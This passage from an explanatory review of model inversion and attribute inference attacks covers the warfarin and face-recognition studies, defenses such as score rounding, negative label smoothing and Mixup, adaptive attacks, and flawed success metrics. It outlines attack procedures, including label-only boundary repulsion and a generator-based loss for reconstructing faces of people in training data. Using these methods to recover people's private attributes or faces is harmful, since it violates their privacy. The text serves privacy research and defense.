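| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | 3,096 | 22 minutes |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | 4,729 | 12 minutes |

To test whether the reconstructions looked like the right people, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a reconstructed face and five photographs, and had to pick the matching person or answer that the person was not there. The target was present in 80% of the tasks. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time.

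For softmax regression, the study's introduction gives an average accuracy above 80%, but its results section gives 75% for all tasks and up to 87% for those in which the target was present. Skilled workers were right in close to 95% of cases. This figure overstates the attack's success because the study defined skilled workers as those who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy, so it selected them partly for the success it then reported. The other two models produced blurrier faces, and workers did worse with them, but still at least twice as well as chance.

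### What the picture is

Softmax regression shows most clearly why the recovered face is typical of the person's class and not a copy of a stored photograph. The model has one parameter for each combination of pixel and name. Each training step on a photograph of the target adds a little of that photograph to the target's parameters, and each step on a photograph of someone else subtracts a little of that one. The attack turns the resulting blend back into a picture in only five or six steps, because each parameter applies directly to a pixel.

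Shokri and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), describe the result of model inversion as an average of the features that characterize a class. In face recognition, the result is recognizable only because every training picture in the class shows the same person. When they ran the same kind of attack on a model that sorts pictures into ten types of object, such as airplanes and cats, the resulting images were unrecognizable.

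A person whose face an attacker can reconstruct may not care whether the reconstruction matches a particular photograph. Mehnaz and colleagues note that a model that learns the general look of each class well, without memorizing any single example, will probably remain vulnerable to this kind of attack. The model needs some description of employee 17's face to recognize her in a new photograph.

The deeper networks in the study recognized faces more accurately but gave worse reconstructions, probably because many pictures can get a high confidence score without looking like a face. Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023) explain in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* that a model assigns each class large regions of the space of possible pictures, including regions far from any natural image. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, considers early attempts to invert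 even simple neural networks unconvincing, and introduces an attack with a generative prior, an image generator trained on public data that keeps the search among realistic faces.

### Rounding the score and rearranging the tree

Fredrikson and colleagues tried two defenses. For decision trees, they controlled how early the training algorithm could use the answer to the sensitive question. They drew 100 random samples of the steak data, each with 90% of the rows, and trained trees with the infidelity question at each of 12 priority levels. The attack worked worst when the question was near the top or bottom of the tree. With the question at the very top, the trees predicted steak preferences most accurately, and the attack's accuracy was only 1% above always guessing "no".

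This is less reassuring than it sounds, because accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. The original white-box attack beat the same baseline by only 3.5 percentage points, yet it exposed 12 people. A one-point advantage could still expose three. The trees were also a weak test of how much accuracy the defense sacrifices, since they predicted steak preference correctly for only 30% to 40% of respondents at any level.

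The defense for faces was to round the confidence scores. It works only against black-box attackers, who cannot calculate the gradient directly and have to estimate it by changing one pixel at a time slightly and observing how the score moves. Each gradient estimate takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 in all. At 70 milliseconds a query, a single step takes 24 minutes. Softmax regression needs few steps, and the black-box pictures looked identical to the white-box ones. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that recovering one face from either of the other networks would take 50 to 80 days.

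A tiny change to one pixel barely moves the score, so rounding can hide the effect. If a change raises the confidence from 0.0310 to 0.0312, a service that rounds to the nearest 0.05 will report 0.05 both times, and the attacker will conclude that the pixel does not matter. With this rounding, the attack on softmax regression no longer produced a recognizable face. With rounding to the nearest 0.1, it produced no image at all, probably because every score near the blank image rounded to zero.

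Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that model owners can avoid these attacks with negligible loss of usefulness. But they tested the defended models only against the same attacks, and they acknowledge that they had not tested whether an attacker could adapt.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can copy a model through its query interface and then run the white-box attack on the copy. They sent 41,216 queries to the softmax face model and fitted a copy of its 412,160 parameters to the answers. For all 40 people, the faces recovered from the copy looked the same as those from the real model. Attacking all 40 directly through the query interface would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying does not require detecting the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, so rounding hurts it less. In tests on other softmax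 models, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the copying. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. They did not test steps as coarse as 0.05, so the rounding that defeated the face attack may also hamper the copying.

Attackers can also adapt by doing without the scores. Mehnaz and colleagues built a version of their survey attack that sees only the predicted labels, so rounding cannot stop it, and it performs about as well as the version that uses confidence scores. *Label Only Model Inversion* (2022) does the same for faces. Attackers who use confidence scores no longer need 50 days, either. Dionysiou and colleagues search among generated faces instead of changing single pixels, and their fastest method took about 21 seconds per face. Participants in their user study recognized 60% of the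 faces on average.

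## Does inversion expose the people in the training data, or anyone the model describes?

An attacker who knows a patient's warfarin dose can guess her VKORC1 genotype from the formula even if the consortium's 21 sites have no record of her. Researchers disagree about whether that violates her privacy. The question matters to any hospital that has to tell patients what they risk by letting it use their records.

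### The case for calling it science

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to treating inversion as a privacy attack in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning, and *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* cites it for the view that statistical inference is "science". Applied to warfarin, the objection is that the formula describes human biology, in which people with the A variant of VKORC1 need less of the drug. The consortium would have found the same relationship if any one patient had been left out, so the formula reveals as much about someone who never took part as about someone who did.

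Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) made the argument at more length in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, during a dispute over the 2020 US census. Other researchers had found that they could predict voters' race from surname and address about equally well whether or not the census data had differential privacy, and doubted that the protection was adequate. Bun and colleagues replied with the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Because medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude that his risk is elevated. The research was finished before he was born, so it cannot have violated his privacy, and "to conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." They also point out that the census prediction changes when a voter moves across the country, because it depends on her name and address and would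 be the same for anyone else who had them.

The warfarin case fits this argument well because an attacker did not need the consortium's formula. Researchers had already published the average dose for each VKORC1 genotype. A patient on 24 mg a week takes about 3.4 mg a day, which is closest to the 2.7 mg average for patients with two low-dose versions of the gene (A/A). The formula leads to the same guess.

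### The reply

The computer scientist Graham Cormode had published an answer in 2011, five years before McSherry's post. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, by Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans, credits him with the point that a model creates a privacy risk if it lets people guess an individual's personal information more accurately, whether or not her record was in the training data.

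Suppose several hospitals train a model and it learns that a certain pattern in routine blood tests is associated with heavy drinking. An insurer could then use the model on an applicant who has never been a patient at any of them. She would be worse off because of the model, even though her record was not in the training data.

The example of Mr. S is persuasive partly because everybody already knows that smoking causes cancer. Jayaraman and Evans accept that a model adds no risk when the attacker could make the same inference from public knowledge. But if nobody has published the pattern behind the inference, the attacker learns it from the model.

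McSherry's side asks what would change if one patient withdrew her record, which is also the comparison differential privacy makes. Cormode asks what would change if nobody released the model. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) rejects Cormode's kind of comparison because it counts anything learned from a release as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. That is a good reason not to define privacy by that comparison, but the insurer's applicant would still want to know what the release changed.

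### Patients inside and outside the training data

The original studies can help to settle how much depends on taking part, because Fredrikson and colleagues ran their attacks on both groups. In 2014 they also attacked the 853 patients whose records they had held back from training. Fredrikson and colleagues guessed VKORC1 correctly about 3 percentage points more often for the training patients, and their AUC was 4 points higher. For CYP2C9 the gaps were 1.5 and 2 points. (The study's introduction puts the VKORC1 accuracy gap at 4 points, but the results section says 3.)

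If an attacker scores a random A/A patient and a random G/G patient on how likely each is to be A/A, the AUC is the probability that the A/A patient gets the higher score. With three genotypes, the measure averages over every pair of genotypes. A gain of 4 points means that the attacker ranks about four more pairs of patients in every hundred correctly.

Fredrikson and colleagues divided the data in 100 ways and found that the gap persisted on average, so it was probably not an accident of one division. But it was small compared with the attack's overall improvement in accuracy, from 36% for always guessing the most common genotype to as much as 58%. With a gap of 3 points, the attack would have been right for about 55% of the patients outside the training data, so most of the improvement applied to them too.

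By contrast, the 2015 survey attacks worked much better on people in the training data. BigML's users had trained their decision trees on every row, which left no outsiders for comparison, so Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 trees of their own on random halves of the data and attacked both halves. In their discussion, they report that precision was up to 70% higher and recall up to 20% higher for people in the training half. In their summary, they report that the white-box attack on the steak survey had 593 times better precision and 371 times better recall for people in the training data.

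Both statements can be true only if the attack's precision was around 70% for the training half and 0.1% for the other half. The second figure is hard to believe, because about 17% of the respondents had cheated, so naming people at random would be right about 17% of the time. An average that low could arise if the attack named no one from the other half for most of the trees and the researchers counted each of those trees as zero. The multiples may also be a mistake. The figures of 70% and 20% are safer to use, and they still show a large gap.

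The difference between the two studies probably comes from the models. A tree that divides 166 people among many paths can leave some paths with only one or two people. If the only person on a path has cheated, the count on that path reveals it. An outsider who gives the same answers to the other questions ends up on the same path, so the attacker infers that she has cheated too, based on someone else's answer. A linear formula has far fewer parameters than patients, and every patient influences all of them a little, so it can't store one patient's genotype.

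### Overfitting and membership

A model overfits when it picks up details peculiar to its training records and so does better on them than on new ones. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) showed how overfitting leads to both membership inference and attribute inference.

Suppose a model's loss always lies between 0 and 1, and averages 0.2 on training records and 0.5 on new ones. An attacker who has someone's full record computes the model's loss on it and guesses "member" with probability one minus the loss. On average, the attacker guesses "member" for 80% of members and 50% of non-members. The attacker's advantage is the 30-point difference between these rates, which equals the difference between the two average losses. If the model did not overfit, this attacker would have no advantage.

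An attacker can use the same membership test to infer a missing attribute. To guess whether a woman smokes, he tests her record once with "yes" filled in and once with "no". If only one version passes, he chooses it, and if both pass, he chooses the more common answer. This works only if smoking influences the model's output, because otherwise both versions have the same loss.

Conversely, an attack that infers attributes more accurately for members than for outsiders can be used to infer membership. Suppose an attack correctly infers whether someone smokes for 70% of members and 60% of outsiders. Someone who already knows whether a person smokes can leave out that answer, run the attack, and guess that the person is a member if the attack gets it right. He will guess "member" for 70% of members and 60% of outsiders, which is a 10-point advantage at membership inference. Therefore, a model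 that gives no advantage at membership inference cannot give one at attribute inference either.

But "advantage" here covers only the 10 points, and the theorem doesn't limit the 60%, which is what the outsiders care about. According to *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025), an ideal learning algorithm would extract information about the population and nothing particular to its training data. A dosing formula trained by such an algorithm would give an attacker no advantage in Yeom's sense, but he could still use it to guess the genotype of anyone whose dose he knew.

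Some researchers think the risk to participants is also exaggerated. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) describes an attacker who wants to know whether her neighbor Neil was in a training set. If she finds a record that matches what she knows about him, it may belong to someone else of the same age, sex and job, unless the training data cover the whole population. If they do, she already knew that Neil was a member. She could still learn his income, but only if all the records that match him show a similar one. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review of membership attacks in which none was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that did not overfit.

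Domingo-Ferrer's argument sets a high standard by asking whether attackers can be certain, when an insurer would act on much less. Alice also knows only a few facts about Neil, whereas the attackers in the survey experiments knew nearly all of each person's other answers, and few strangers will match a person on all of those.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) concludes that membership attacks, as researchers usually test them, do not measure privacy loss in any meaningful way. Researchers usually take a pool of people, select some at random for training, and check whether the attacker can tell who was selected. For a model of lung cancer patients, everyone in the pool has lung cancer, so finding out who was selected reveals no diagnosis. This conclusion goes too far, because an attacker who can detect the selection may also be able to detect a patient among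 healthy neighbors. But the experiments do not show how often the attacker would succeed.

### Could the attacker have guessed without the model?

If an attack works equally well on people outside the training data, the attacker may be learning about them from the model, or he may already know enough to guess without it. Jayaraman and Evans separated these possibilities by comparing attacks with imputation, which doesn't use the model. From the records of 925,128 patients at 441 Texas hospitals, they took 50,000 to train a neural network to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The sensitive fact was whether a patient was Hispanic, as about 28% were. The attacker knew everything else about 10,000 of the training patients and had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic.

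He also had a set of similar records with the ethnicity filled in, which he could use in several ways:

- For imputation, he trained a separate network on these records to predict ethnicity from the other features, and never touched the hospitals' model.
- For the black-box attack, he entered "Hispanic" in each patient's record and checked how confident the model was in the procedure that the patient really had.
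- For the white-box attack, he looked inside the model for the ten units whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity, and measured how active they were for each patient.
- He could also combine either attack with imputation, using a small decision tree to weigh the two results.

The table shows the precision of his 100 guesses, averaged over five runs. Picking patients at random would give 0.28.

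| Method | 5,000 similar records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 records, the model did not help the attacker. The differences between 0.62, 0.60 and 0.64 are smaller than the variation between runs. By itself, the black-box attack did no better than chance, so its 0.60 came from the imputation.

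With 50 records, imputation was slightly worse than chance, and white-box access to the model doubled its precision, making up for the lack of data. Results were similar for a network that predicted income from census records, where the attacker looked for Asian respondents, about 6% of the total. With 500 records, imputation reached a precision of 0.25, while the white-box attack alone reached 0.82. But imputation from so few records is erratic, since in the census test it did better with 50 records (0.55) than with 500.

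The model also helped the attacker when his own records were unrepresentative. With 5,000 records from small Texas hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, the precision of imputation fell from 0.62 to 0.44, while the white-box attack alone stayed at 0.49.

The white-box attack put some patients at greater risk than these averages suggest. In each run, Jayaraman and Evans found about 76 patients whom imputation confidently classified as non-Hispanic, the majority group, but the white-box attack marked as Hispanic. About 39 of them were Hispanic. To test whether the model had memorized these 39, the researchers deleted their records and retrained it. The attack still exposed about 23 of them, and it exposed about 11 other patients for the first time.

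The remaining 16 or so may have become safer because their records were removed, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the change. The 11 new cases show that a patient's exposure can change between runs even when her own record stays in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the attack draws on what the model has learned about the population, and that whether a person's record was in the training data made no difference to her risk. But they tested only two datasets and one kind of network. The decision trees trained on the steak survey suggest that a model which divides its training data more finely could give a different result.

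### The dispute since 2025

Imputation needs records that include the sensitive fact, and an attacker may have trouble getting good ones. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) argues that Jayaraman and Evans therefore made imputation look too strong. Mehnaz had led the work on the survey attacks that compare a model's answers to "yes" and "no", which were among the attacks that had lost to imputation. The new study compared these attacks with imputation from data that matched the training data and from data that did not. The table gives the share of people for whom each method guessed correctly.

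| Data | Attack using confidence scores | Attack using labels only | Imputation, matching data | Imputation, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 census) | 70.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Texas hospitals | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 51.6% |
| 2019 census | 62.6% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

On the first two datasets, both attacks beat imputation from mismatched data, as Kabir and colleagues predicted. On the 2019 census, even imputation from mismatched data did slightly better than the attacks. These results only partly support the study's broader claim that realistic imputation is likely to do worse than attacking the model. How realistic each attacker is also depends on what information they can get. Mehnaz's attacks need no outside records, but they need all of a person's other features and the label that the model was trained to predict.

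Kabir and colleagues made a stronger case by looking at groups. Their attacker measures how much the model's confidence shifts when the sensitive answer is changed. A large shift within one group, such as an occupation, suggests that the answer and the model's output are closely related there, so the attacker concentrates on that group. For the most exposed tenth of the Adult data, the label-only attack inferred the answer correctly for 86.8% of people, against 77.9% for imputation from matching data. Adult is the most natural test, because the researchers selected records in the other two datasets to create large differences between groups.

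These results support Cormode's position more than the claim that participants face a special risk. The attack exploits a relationship within a group, so a group member whose record was not in the training data would be about as exposed, if that data resembled the population. The study measures whether the model helps the attacker, but not how much the training records matter.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) extends Jayaraman and Evans's point to synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. An attacker can train an ordinary imputation tool on the published table and use it to fill in a real person's missing details, so any improvement in imputation tools also improves the attack.

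### Separating the two harms

A study can measure the risk of taking part in training by running the same attack on two models, one trained on the target's data and one trained only on other people's. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) does this for models that fill gaps in data recorded over time. The two models have the same architecture and settings, so if the attacker does consistently better with the one trained on the target's data, that model has probably memorized something about her.

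Measuring the risk created by the model's existence requires a different comparison, between an attacker who has the model and one who has only the same outside knowledge. *DeSIA* (2025) notes that recent studies of attribute inference, often on image models, report results with and without access to the model.

For warfarin, taking part in the study made an attacker's guesses about a patient's genotype more accurate by about 3 percentage points. The dosing formula raised accuracy for everyone by at most about 19 points, from 36% to 55%. The true increase was probably smaller, since an attacker could have used the published average doses instead, but Fredrikson and colleagues did not test that.

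A patient can avoid the first of these risks by refusing to let the hospital use her record, but, as Jayaraman and Evans point out, refusing does not protect her from the second. Only the people who release the model can reduce the second risk, by limiting who may use the model and what it reveals.

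## Can deep neural networks be inverted, and how far can the reported success rates be trusted?

A face-recognition model can expose only the people whose photographs it was trained on, because it has no class for anyone else. If a hospital trains one on its staff to control access to the drug cabinets, an employee can stay out of the model by withholding her photographs. The model therefore puts her at risk only if she takes part, and the size of that risk depends on how well an attack works.

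The 2015 face attack worked best on the simplest network it was tested on. *The Secret Revealer* ran it against three deep networks trained to recognize 1,000 celebrities. Deep networks have many layers of parameters between the pixels and the names. A separate classifier that could recognize the same people almost never identified the right person from the reconstructed faces.

### Why searching pixel by pixel fails

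Against a deep network, the 2015 attack's search can get stuck at a picture that no small change improves, even though much better pictures exist.

A more serious problem is that the search can succeed without producing a face. Jia and colleagues' failed reconstructions were meaningless patterns, yet the target networks assigned every one to the right name. Training uses only photographs of faces, so nothing forces the network to give low scores to other pictures. Researchers call an input that exploits this kind of error an adversarial example.

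### Searching among realistic faces

Jia and colleagues restricted the search to pictures that look like faces. Their attack has two stages, and the first uses only public photographs, which don't need to be labeled with names or include the target. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. A second network, the discriminator, learns to score real photographs higher for realism than generated ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that score higher.

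The attacker also rewards the generator when different latent vectors produce images that the target network processes differently. Without this reward, the generator might produce faces that the target network all processes similarly, leaving the attacker no way to choose between them.

In the second stage, the attacker leaves the generator alone and searches for the latent vector z that minimizes

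loss(z) = −D(G(z)) − 100 × log C(G(z))

Here G(z) is the generated picture, D is the discriminator's realism score and C is the target model's confidence that the picture shows the target. The first term is the prior loss, which penalizes unrealistic pictures, and the second is the identity loss, weighted by 100. Raising the confidence from 1% to 90% lowers the second term from 460 to about 11, so it reduces the total loss unless the realism score falls by about 450. The attacker starts from five random vectors, takes 1,500 steps from each, and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

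The private data were 30,000 photographs of the 1,000 celebrities, and the generator learned from photographs of other people in the same collection. The table shows how often the separate classifier recognized the target. That classifier correctly identified people in real photographs about 96% of the time.

| Target network | 2015 attack | Generator without the target model | Generator with the target model | Same, target among the top five guesses |
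|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The third column shows what an attacker could achieve from public data alone, as imputation does for survey answers. This baseline matters more when the attacker already has part of the photograph. When the middle of the face was masked, the attack succeeded for 78% to 82% of targets, while filling in the gap from public data alone succeeded for 34%. The model therefore added 44 to 48 percentage points.

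Jia and colleagues also attacked a network that reads handwritten digits and one that detects diseases in chest X-rays. On the digits, the attack's accuracy was 80%, compared with 40% for the 2015 attack. On the X-rays, it was 71%, compared with 14% for the 2015 attack, which is no better than guessing among the seven classes. Because those classes are diseases, the 71% means that a second network could usually tell which disease a generated X-ray was meant to show. It isn't evidence that the attack recovered information about any patient.

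### Why better models are easier to invert

The same study includes a theorem that links a model's usefulness to its vulnerability. Split each record into a sensitive part s, such as the masked area of a face, and the rest, r. For a label y, the predictive power of the sensitive part is

U(r, y) = average of [log p(y | s, r) − log p(y | r)]

where p is the model's probability and the average runs over the values that s really takes in records with that label. It measures how much the sensitive part raises the model's confidence in the right answer.

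As in the warfarin attack, the attacker combines the model with general knowledge of how common each value of s is to estimate the probability of each value. The theorem is that if one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every label, the probabilities the attacker derives from the first are at least as close to the truth. This is because the attacker's distance from the truth, measured by the KL divergence (the usual measure of distance between two probability distributions), equals a quantity that does not depend on the model, minus U.

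For example, suppose that half of all male employees have a beard, and employee 17 always does. Model A gives employee 17's name a probability of 0.9 when shown his face with a beard and 0.1 without one. Model B gives 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker who starts from even odds will put the probability that employee 17 has a beard at 90% using model A and 60% using model B. Model A relies more on the beard to tell people apart, so it reveals more about whether he has one.

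The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good estimate of how common each sensitive value is and makes the best possible use of the model, whereas a real search can get stuck. The theorem also concerns what is typical of a label, not particular training records. This explains an apparent conflict with Yeom and colleagues, who tied attribute inference to overfitting, which makes a model worse at predicting new cases. Their attacker already knows how features and labels are related in the population, so he can gain only from the peculiarities of the training records, while Jia and colleagues' attacker tries to learn that relationship.

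An experiment in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) fits the theorem well. They shuffled the names on a set of face photographs and trained a network until it had memorized almost every wrong name. The network recognized almost nobody in new photographs, and a modern inversion attack against it failed. It should have been the easiest target if inversion worked by retrieving stored photographs.

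In another test, the researchers deleted about 98% of the pixels in each photograph before training the network. The attack still succeeded for 59% of its reconstructions, compared with 63% for a similarly accurate network trained on whole photographs. The generator can supply most of a face, so the attacker needs the model only for what distinguishes that face from others.

### What later attacks no longer need

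The attack by Jia and colleagues requires the model's parameters, a generator trained for the purpose, and public photographs similar to the private ones. When the generator was trained on a different collection, with more people in sunglasses, the attack's accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Cropping and aligning the photographs recovered much of the loss.

*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to train a generator by reusing StyleGAN2, a face generator that anyone can download, against many models. The attacker generates many faces, keeps those that the target model scores highest, and improves them step by step. The attacker then keeps only the faces that still score well after random cropping, because a picture that scores well only in one exact position is probably a fluke.

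They also replaced the usual identity loss with the Poincaré loss. The usual loss has a gradient with respect to the target's score equal to the confidence minus one, so at 99% confidence its magnitude is only 0.01 and the search almost stops. The Poincaré loss keeps the picture changing at that stage.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, made the attack less dependent on public photographs that resemble the private ones. In their generator, StyleGAN2, the early layers control features such as pose and face shape, and the later layers control details. After finding a good latent vector, the attacker also adjusts the values passed between the layers, one layer at a time, so that the generator can produce faces it would not normally produce. The attacker limits the size of each adjustment to keep the images looking like faces.

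Other researchers removed the need for the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) uses only confidence scores to guide the search through the generator's faces. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, had already managed without the scores. Their method assumes that the most typical face of a class lies far from the boundary with any other class:

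1. The attacker generates faces until the model labels one as employee 17.
2. He generates a ring of slightly different faces around it, by moving the latent vector a fixed distance in many random directions, and asks the model to label each of them.
3. If some of them get another person's name, he averages those directions and moves the opposite way.
4. If all of them are labeled employee 17, he makes the ring larger and repeats the process.
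5. He stops when he cannot find room for a larger ring.

A later method, LOKT, uses the labels to train substitutes for the target model and then runs white-box attacks on them, according to *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026). An attacker who sees only labels must still have a suitable generator and know what kind of picture the model classifies.

### Changing how the model learns

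Differential privacy did little to stop Jia and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits, and several groups have designed defenses against inversion itself. Most of them change how the owner trains the model:

- The mutual information defense (MID) adds a penalty to the loss that grows with how much the model's output depends on the details of the photograph.
- Bilateral dependency optimization (BiDO) has two extra terms. One penalizes dependence between the photograph and the network's internal representation of it, and the other rewards dependence between that representation and the name.
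- TL-DMI starts from a network that has already learned from public images, freezes its early layers, and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. Fewer parameters can then hold private information.
- Negative label smoothing changes the answers that the model learns to give. With five employees, the correct answer is normally 1 for the right name and 0 for the other four. With a smoothing value of −0.05, it becomes 1.04 for the right name and −0.01 for each of the others. No probability can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so training keeps pushing the model toward greater certainty.

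The first three rest on the idea that a model that keeps less information about its inputs has less to leak. Torp and colleagues tested this idea using the same measure of dependence as BiDO's designers. BiDO did not reduce the dependence between the photographs and the network's first internal representation. The value was 73.7 with the defense and 71.7 without it. When Torp and colleagues changed BiDO's settings until the value fell to 2.2, the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.

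Torp and colleagues found a better explanation in adversarial examples. Changing every pixel by at most 0.05% of the brightness range lowered an undefended network's accuracy from 95.8% to 89.9%, but it lowered the accuracy of a network trained with TL-DMI from 91.1% to zero. They argue that these defenses push a network toward relying on faint patterns that people cannot see. Networks can recognize people partly by such patterns, but an attacker who recovers them does not get a recognizable face.

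To test whether this reliance causes the protection, they trained networks to favor the faint patterns, and the attack's accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. They call the method anti-adversarial training, or AT-AT. However, tiny changes to a picture can fool the resulting model, which is a problem if it controls a door lock.

Negative label smoothing works differently, by making the model overconfident on strangers' faces. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured each model's confidence in the name it chose for a stranger. The average was 0.42 for an undefended network, 0.60 for one trained with BiDO and 0.90 for one trained with negative label smoothing. The attacker's search also starts from strangers' faces, because the generator has never seen the target. If the model already assigns a stranger's face to employee 17 with near-total confidence, the search has little room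 to improve and stops far from his real face.

An attacker who has the parameters can correct for this. A network calculates a raw score for each name, then converts the scores to probabilities. If two names are 10 points apart, the higher one gets a probability of 99.995%. Dividing all the scores by 10 reduces the gap to one point and the probability to 73%. The order of the names does not change, but the search can again distinguish better faces from worse ones. When Zhang and colleagues increased the divisor from 4 to 35, the attack's accuracy on defended models rose from below 30% to 84%, close to the 90% for the undefended model.

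Overconfidence also makes the model worse at rejecting strangers. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold on its drug cabinets so that 95% of attempts by real staff succeed. At that threshold, an undefended model would have accepted 19% of the strangers in Zhang and colleagues' test, and the model with negative label smoothing would have accepted 98%. The second model was still 92% accurate on known people, so a test that used only staff photographs would have missed the problem.

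Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup instead, a common training method that blends pairs of photographs and their names. On ResNet-152, it reduced the attack's accuracy from 86% to 11%, lowered the model's accuracy in recognizing people by less than two percentage points, and made the model less confident about strangers. But they tested it only against attacks run with the usual settings.

### Successes that look like someone else

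Nearly all of these success rates come from the same kind of test. Researchers train a second classifier, the evaluator, on the same private photographs as the target model, and count a reconstruction as a success if the evaluator assigns it to the target class. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examined what this test counts as a success.

In one study, researchers attacked a network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, and collected the reconstructions that did not look like the target. The standard evaluator still classified 89.04% of these failures as the target. As a control, the researchers took the same number of ordinary photographs of other people and labeled each with a random celebrity's name. The evaluator classified only 0.94% of them as the named celebrity.

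The difference arises because the attack searches for anything that raises the target model's confidence, and some of what it finds are quirks of the model unrelated to the person's appearance. The evaluator often has the same quirks because it learned the same task from the same photographs. Researchers have long known that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another.

Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google, as a more independent judge. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. They did this for 27 combinations of attack, target model, training data and generator. For the Plug & Play attack on the FaceScrub network, the success rate fell from 91.4% on the standard test to 28.4% with Gemini as judge. No combination reached 80%, although several had scored above 90%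 on the standard test. When the generator had been trained on faces in works of art, the rate fell from 72.5% to 1.6%.

Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people judged 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that the people accepted, but also 23% of those they rejected (15% in another comparison in the study). If the same error rates applied to the FaceScrub network, the true success rate would be between about 8% and 17%, even lower than Gemini's 28.4%.

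In the study's comparison with human judgment, however, the standard evaluator wrongly accepted 43.7% of the failures, about half the 89% in the first test. The standard test clearly overstates attack success, but the size of the overstatement depends on which images are tested and who or what judges them.

This also changes which defenses look effective. The table shows the Plug & Play attack on another FaceScrub network, ResNet-101. The RoLSS defense removes one of the network's shortcuts between layers.

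| Defense | Success by the standard evaluator | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| TL-DMI | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| RoLSS | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.6% | 10.5% |

TL-DMI prevented more than half of the reconstructions that the standard test counts as successful, but only about one in eight of those that Gemini judged successful. Most of the reconstructions it prevented would not have looked like the target anyway.

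### Defenses that beat only one attack

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the usual tests underestimate leakage. Researchers normally test a defense using the attack's published settings, even when the defense works by disrupting the search those settings control. Smith and colleagues kept the same generator and target models but made the attacker's steps ten times larger and replaced the Poincaré loss with one of two alternatives. One applies negative label smoothing on the attacker's side so that the search keeps moving even at very high confidence.

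The table gives the share of reconstructions that the standard evaluator accepted for a ResNet-152 network trained on FaceScrub. The last column gives the best result among the original attack and the two adapted ones.

| Training method | Accuracy on real photographs | Original attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
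| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Apart from AT-AT, the increases on FaceScrub ranged from a factor of 1.16 for BiDO to 6.59 for negative label smoothing. In anticipation of such attacks, negative label smoothing had been tested against larger steps and a different loss, but only separately, and Smith and colleagues needed to combine them.

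The Mixup result casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' recommendation but does not refute it, because Smith and colleagues used a milder setting. Most of their blends consist largely of one photograph, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' blends the two photographs often contribute about equally. Neither group ran the adapted attacks against the stronger setting.

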